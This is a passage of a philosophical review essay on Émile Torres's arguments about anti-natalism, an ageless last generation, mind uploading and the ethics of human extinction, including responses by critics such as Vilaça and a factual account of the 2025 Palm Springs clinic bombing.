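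Nicholas Agar thinks we should refuse to upload even if we are unsure whether machines can be conscious. He models the choice on Pascal's wager. If machines can't be conscious, someone who uploads destructively has died for nothing. If they can, the person gains something, but not much compared with staying biological as medicine improves. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* also casts doubt on whether an upload would be you, and cites Massimo Pigliucci, who holds that consciousness depends on biology, like photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate without producing sugar.

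If Pigliucci is right, uploading would not violate (b), because nobody new would come into existence, but (a) would fail because the last generation would have killed itself. If the upload is conscious but is someone else, the original has died and a new being has taken its place, which (b) forbids. Häyry reaches this second conclusion. He thinks uploading would change what a person consists of and break the continuity of the mind, so it would kill us and produce another individual who resembled us. He sees a slim chance of rescuing the idea if the virtual beings could not suffer or had no experiences at all, but he doubts that anyone could guarantee they would not suffer, and he asks what the point of beings without experiences would be.

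Even a small chance that uploading creates new people would matter if 8 billion people uploaded. If the chance were one in ten, the expected number of new people would be 800 million, about six years of births at the current rate. There would also be a one in ten chance that everyone who uploaded had died. Even if an upload were the same person, it could easily be copied. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of uploads, expects them to copy themselves in enormous numbers. A last generation of uploads would have to ban copying as strictly as it banned births.

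Derek Parfit gave a reason to care less about these questions. He imagined a machine that scans and destroys his body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He thought it didn't matter much whether the replica would be him, because it would have his memories, plans and character, and those are what we have reason to want when we want to survive. He said the same of a case in which the machine doesn't destroy his body but leaves him with only a few days to live.

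Parfit's view that a replica is as good as survival would comfort someone about to upload, but an anti-natalist would worry that the replica on Mars may still be a new person who will one day be in pain. For an anti-natalist who follows Benatar, that is enough to make creating it a harm, no matter whose memories it has. Shiffrin's argument leaves more room for uploading, because an upload, unlike a baby, would remember agreeing to the procedure and would probably be glad that it had worked. Strictly, if the upload is a new person, someone else gave that consent. But if memory and intention matter more than identity, as Parfit thought, it is not obvious why the consent should count for nothing. This is probably the best defence of uploading open to a no-extinction anti-natalist, and it requires giving up the idea that (b) is simply about whether a new person exists.

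It would be safer to stick to treatments that keep people in their own bodies, and accept that accidents will slowly reduce their number.

### Does enhancement end one person and start another?

Human enhancement appears in the title of Torres's paper but not in its abstract, so its role in the argument is reconstructed here from the works Torres cites. These include work by Agar and Mark Walker on whether enhancement threatens identity, so enhancement most likely raises a milder form of the problem that uploading raises. Torres also cites Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who argue for improving people's moral dispositions by biological means. Enhancement may therefore also matter because people who don't age would have a strong interest in living among people less inclined to murder.

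The identity objection to enhancement is that a mind can change so much that the original person no longer exists. Schneider puts it to futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, who think a person is a pattern of information and therefore expect to survive uploading. If I am my pattern and enhancement alters it, then a version of me with a vastly better memory, several new senses and different interests may not be me. The theory doesn't specify how much change is too much. Agar worries that very large improvements would cut people off from their own pasts, because they would no longer care about the things they remember.

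Walker defends cognitive enhancement against the objection. One obvious reply is that we have all been through something similar. A two-year-old and the forty-year-old she becomes differ enormously in intelligence and character, but nobody thinks growing up killed the child. If personal identity depends on bodily continuity, enhancement creates no one new, because the organism stays the same. If it depends on psychological continuity, the speed of the change matters. Even an enormous change could leave each year's person closely linked to the last if it were spread over centuries, while the same change made overnight might not.

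The objection also applies to people who never enhance themselves. Parfit distinguished connectedness, which needs direct psychological links such as remembering what one did, from continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of such links. Someone who is 5,000 years old might remember nothing of her first millennium and share none of the aims she had then. If being the same person required connectedness, a very long life would be lived by a series of different people, and staying alive would violate (b). That seems absurd, and an anti-natalist can avoid it by saying that procreation starts a life where there was none, while forgetting and changing do not. On that understanding, slow enhancement doesn't count as procreation either.

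## How does Torres judge human extinction now?

In 2020 Torres asked how an anti-natalist could want humanity to survive. In later work, they ask what would be bad about extinction and answer, with some qualifications, that it would be bad only to the extent that the process of dying out was bad. On this view, if everyone freely stopped having children and nobody suffered for it, the end of humanity would not be bad.

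This answer's framework comes from Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024), a history of the idea from the Presocratics to the present. Torres calls the subject existential ethics. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) explains that the field is young because almost nobody in the West thought humanity could die out until the nineteenth century. Most people believed in a Great Chain of Being, from which no kind of creature could disappear, until Georges Cuvier and others discredited the idea. Christians also expected the world to end in eternal life for believers, so they did not think humanity could simply disappear.

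### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process or event by which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards, when there are no more humans. The difference is roughly like the one between dying and being dead. A person can dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or can mind both.

Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls this the consensus view. The article's main example is a machine far more intelligent than we are that kills everyone within a week. Torres doubts that this will happen and uses it only to ask why it would be bad. People who agree that it would be bad can still disagree about Being Extinct:

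- On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct is bad.
- On the further-loss view, Being Extinct is bad in itself or for what it forecloses, however humanity dies out.
- On the pro-extinctionist view, Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

Parfit's best-known example shows how far apart these views are. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the second war kills 80 million more than the first. An equivalence theorist who thinks badness is proportional to the number of deaths will judge the second war about 1% worse. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war rules out all future generations. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live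 on Earth over the next 10 million years, more than 60,000 for each person alive today. A pro-extinctionist would normally agree that each death makes the war worse, but would add that once everyone has died, the world is better than it would have been with people in it.

Most people, when asked, say the gap is bigger between peace and the first war. They could also think that losing the future matters a good deal, but less than 7.9 billion deaths, so their answer doesn't make them equivalence theorists.

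Most of the verdicts in the table below come from Torres's articles. The verdicts on replacement by posthumans (successors different enough from us to form a new species) are partly inferred by applying Torres's definitions to cases the articles don't spell out.

| How humanity ends | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone freely chooses not to have children | Not bad, if nobody suffers for it | Very bad, even if nobody suffers | An improvement, by a method most pro-extinctionists accept |
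| Everyone dies suddenly and painlessly | Bad if death harms the person who dies, otherwise not | Very bad, mainly for what is lost afterwards | Most would condemn the killing and still prefer the result |
| A violent catastrophe kills everyone | The worst possible catastrophe, because it has the most victims | Worse still, because the future is lost too | Terrible while it lasts, and most would try to prevent it, but the result is better |
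| Posthumans replace us | Depends on what happens to the people alive at the time | Very bad if our species is what matters, possibly fine if worthy successors carry on | Welcome to those who want better successors, unwelcome to those who want all suffering to end |

Equivalence theorists have different reasons for the verdict in the top row. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who counts only effects on actual people, sees nothing bad in people choosing not to have children, and concludes that we have no duty to keep the species going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it didn't affect current people's interests against their will.

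The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view. He saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but thought that if everybody refused to have children it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes." He and other further-loss theorists think extinction could still be wrong even if Going Extinct harmed nobody.

Pro-extinctionists disagree about methods. Benatar accepts only dying-extinction. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which objects to the damage people do to other species, also rejects killing and has the motto "May we live long and die out." The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group with similar environmental concerns, has called for killing everyone. Pro-extinctionists also disagree about whether an empty world would be good or only better than the alternatives. Simon Knutsson thinks it is the best possible world, but he wouldn't call it good.

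### An equivalence theorist "with some qualifications"

In the article on superintelligence, Torres describes themself as "with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist", and thinks we have very strong reasons to prevent catastrophes that could kill everyone. These positions are compatible because a catastrophe of that size would be dreadful even if Being Extinct were not. Torres adds that it could cause a kind of suffering that other catastrophes don't. People comfort each other in hard times by saying that it isn't the end of the world, which would no longer be true. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, a plague leaves the narrator, Lionel Verney, alone on Earth, and much of his misery comes from knowing that nobody else is left.

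Torres qualifies their position in the article's notes. They deny being a pro-extinctionist but have some sympathy for three pro-extinctionist arguments: that existence is inherently bad, that the world as we find it is very bad, and that humans are wrecking the biosphere. They also have some sympathy for further-loss views, including one they call humanism. They conclude that equivalence views "seem to be the most correct", though their own position draws on all three kinds of view.

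The three views can't all be true as overall verdicts, because Being Extinct can't be better than our continued existence, worse than it and irrelevant all at once. But it could be worse in one respect, because music and friendship would end, and better in another, because torture and famine would end. Someone who couldn't say whether the loss or the gain was greater might reasonably concentrate on the suffering and death involved in Going Extinct, as an equivalence theorist does. This is a reconstruction, and it departs from the strict equivalence view, on which Being Extinct has no moral significance.

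The argument from the state of the world challenges Torres's position more than the other two do. Torres tentatively accepts its premise, calling themself an empirical pessimist, and supports it with a long list of figures, including 1.2 billion people in acute poverty and about 50 million in slavery. A list of harms can't show that life is bad on balance unless one also counts the goods, and a reviewer of the article pointed out that the number of people who are well off may be growing too. Torres replied that suffering counts for more than happiness. But if the world is very bad and suffering has extra weight, it is not obvious why Being Extinct wouldn't be better. Torres doesn't explain why they don't draw that conclusion, except to allow that their pessimism may be wrong.

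This may help explain why Torres has been called "pro-extinctionist", a label they reject. Andrew Anthony used it in a July 2023 profile on the Guardian's website, although he also reported that Torres did not in practice "wish to see or promote" extinction. He attributed to Torres the view that extinction would not be inherently bad if it came about without violence, for instance through falling birth rates. That is an equivalence view, whereas a pro-extinctionist has to go further and hold that a world without people would be better.

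### The Palm Springs bombing

In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a homemade bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called the attack terrorism and tied it to "antinatalist beliefs". The following month, in a Truthdig article titled *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres pointed out that most anti-natalists, including Benatar, reject violence and want to persuade people through argument to stop having children.

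Torres attributes the attack to efilism ("life" spelled backwards), which combines anti-natalism with the pro-mortalist view that suicide, and on one interpretation murder, can be justified to spare people further suffering. Torres traces efilism to negative utilitarianism and estimates that it has perhaps a few hundred adherents. In Torres's framework, Benatar and the efilists agree that Being Extinct would be better. Their disagreement, which mattered in Palm Springs, is about which ways of Going Extinct are permissible.

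Torres concludes too quickly that negative utilitarianism requires people to destroy the world. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering also has to consider what an attempt would do. A bomb at a clinic hurts people, frightens many more and does almost nothing to lower the number of births. This practical objection is a weaker safeguard than Benatar's, though, because it would no longer apply if someone found a method that worked.

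### What is left of the 2020 puzzle?

Torres ended the Truthdig essay by appealing to readers who, like Torres, value our species and think it should "survive and flourish." This is very close to claim (a) of the 2020 paper, that humanity's continued survival is something to value. It is hard to reconcile with an article published only weeks later, where Torres says there would be nothing bad about extinction if nobody suffered and no lives were cut short. Torres's sympathy for humanism may explain the difference. Or Torres may be attached to humanity without thinking that its absence would be bad, as someone can love an old custom and accept that people are free to let it die out.

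Claim (a) looks most like a further-loss view, because someone who values humanity's survival will usually count its end as a loss even if everyone dies peacefully. This made (a) hard to combine with (b), the claim that procreation is wrong. An equivalence theorist can accept (b) much more easily. If people stop having children and humanity eventually ends, the equivalence theorist sees nothing to regret in the result, so nobody needs to become immortal to make the position acceptable.

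An equivalence theorist would still have to worry about hardship among the last people. Functional immortality would ease that hardship because people who didn't age would need far less care, and unlike Benatar's gradual phasing-out, it wouldn't involve creating anyone. The equivalence theorist therefore has a reason to want Torres's ageless last generation, and humanity's survival would be a by-product.

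For those who do hold (a), the later work helps show which losses an ageless last generation would avoid. Some further-loss theorists regret that extinction would leave work unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, but people who lived for thousands of years could continue it. They could also look after the works of art that would otherwise decay in empty museums. Hans Jonas thought that humans must survive because, as far as we know, they are the only beings able to take moral responsibility, and the last generation would have that ability too. Günther Anders, who wrote about the threat of nuclear war, feared that extinction would bring a "second death" to everyone who had already died, since nobody would remember them, but an ageless generation could continue to do so.

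But it could not replace Sagan's 500 trillion people, so it would not satisfy anyone who regards their absence as the main loss.

There is little evidence that the 2020 paper influenced the later framework. Neither of the 2025 articles discussed here cites it, though the one on superintelligence has 83 references. One episode of the Exploring Antinatalism Podcast credited Torres with both the paper and the forthcoming book in its introduction, which shows a continuing interest in the subject but not that the paper led to the book. The equivalence view is also not a retraction, because Torres argued in 2020 that (a) and (b) were compatible, and they could be compatible even if (a) were false.

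### Who counts as human?

The word "humanity" can mean only our species, *Homo sapiens*, or it can include our successors. Nick Bostrom has defined it broadly as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they are not biological. Torres also distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If the last human died in 2200 and left behind a thriving society of conscious machines, that would be terminal but not final extinction, and humanity in the broad sense might not have gone extinct.

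In 2020 Torres treated uploading as a possible means of survival. Even if an upload is the same person as the original, uploading could still make humanity extinct on the narrow meaning. If all 8 billion people uploaded, nobody would have died, but no living member of *Homo sapiens* would remain. That might satisfy someone who valued (a) for the sake of the people, but not someone who valued the species. It would also fail to avoid the "biological extinction" that the 2020 plan was meant to prevent.

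Torres now rejects uploading on two grounds. In their 2025 Tech Policy Press essay, they argue that an upload would not be you, because copies of a program could run in France and China at once but a single self can't be in both places. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Torres adds that uploaded minds would be a new species. They would be bodiless and ageless, and could share memories so easily that the boundaries between individuals would start to dissolve. Torres calls them "digital posthumans" and presents their arrival as a way for our species to disappear.

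Torres objects to uploading but not to technology in the body as such. They say pacemakers and cochlear implants improve human life without turning people into something else. Medical treatments that stopped ageing might be acceptable for the same reason. But Torres also considers it pro-extinctionist to want to turn people into immortal biological beings fundamentally unlike us. A last generation would therefore have to stay recognisably human to meet Torres's current standard.

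The pro-extinctionist label fits some advocates of successors well, such as the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that we should "engineer our extinction" once the resources we use could give artificial creatures better lives. It fits Toby Ord less well, because he expects humanity to be transformed if it flourishes but nowhere says that our species should end. Torres calls indifference to what happens to *Homo sapiens* after posthumans arrive "extinction neutralism", and argues that in practice it amounts to pro-extinctionism, because posthumans would have little reason to let us use up their resources. That may be a good reason to fear posthumans, but it is a prediction about how they would behave, and someone who rejects it can welcome successors without wanting humans to die out.

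The equivalence view also limits what Torres can say against successors. If people freely stopped having children and left the planet to machines, an equivalence theorist would not object to the absence of humans. Torres's objection must therefore rest mainly on what would happen to people during the transition. The 2026 essay gives such reasons. Torres predicts, for example, that the rich will reserve uploading for themselves and that the change will come whether or not everyone else wants it. But Torres seems to go further in the appeal to side with "Team Human", treating the end of the species as a loss in its own right.

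Torres has also become less tolerant of the broad meaning. In a 2023 essay for Aeon, which *‘Humanity’* quotes, they wrote that people can define "humanity" and "extinction" in "many different, equally legitimate ways." By 2025 they were calling the broad meaning a linguistic trick that lets people claim to oppose extinction while working to replace our species. These statements are compatible, because a legitimate definition can still mislead people who don't know it is being used. But Greaves and MacAskill state their definition openly, so it is hard to accuse them of trickery.

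### Vilaça's reply

In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) concedes that Torres's three views may be useful as an introduction to the debate, but makes three criticisms of the article.

Vilaça's first objection is to Torres's scholarship. Torres says that philosophers lack a robust framework for judging extinction, and Vilaça replies that they haven't reviewed enough of the literature to know. He reports that Google Scholar returned 259 results for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework". This is weak evidence, since it doesn't show that any of those texts has a framework for judging extinction. He is more convincing when he objects that Torres announces a consensus with little evidence and relies on two texts by Bostrom for what transhumanists think. He also finds it unclear why Torres's three main views should be the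 main ones. Torres could answer that Being Extinct must be worse than continuing to exist, better, or neither. But "neither" covers more than the equivalence view, since Mogensen's work on neutrality suggests that two outcomes can be incomparable rather than equally good.

Vilaça's second objection is that Torres takes an exotic threat too seriously. He and Nicholas Agar have argued that "charismatic" dangers such as superintelligence draw attention away from others that may deserve it more. This objection barely weakens the framework, because Torres doesn't endorse the scenario and the three views apply equally well to a pandemic.

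Vilaça's third complaint concerns the word "eugenics". In a footnote, Torres objects to the "digital eugenics" that Vilaça himself "explores" in a 2024 paper with Andrea Lavazza, who was one of the reviewers of Torres's article. Lavazza and Vilaça imagine that humanity faces imminent, unpreventable extinction, and ask whether it would be better to leave behind silicon-based successors that preserve some of what is valuable in us than to do nothing. Vilaça is right that this is not pro-extinctionism, because our species is doomed in the example either way, and successors would only keep terminal extinction from being final as well. It also doesn't match Torres's description of digital eugenicists as people who want to do away with biology altogether. Torres could point out that Lavazza and Vilaça discuss how to select the successors' characteristics, and suggest that an algorithm might do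 it, which has something in common with eugenics in the older sense of choosing which traits to pass on. But that would be a much milder charge. Torres's July 2026 essay doesn't respond to this criticism, and it uses the term "digital eschatology" but not the word "eugenics".
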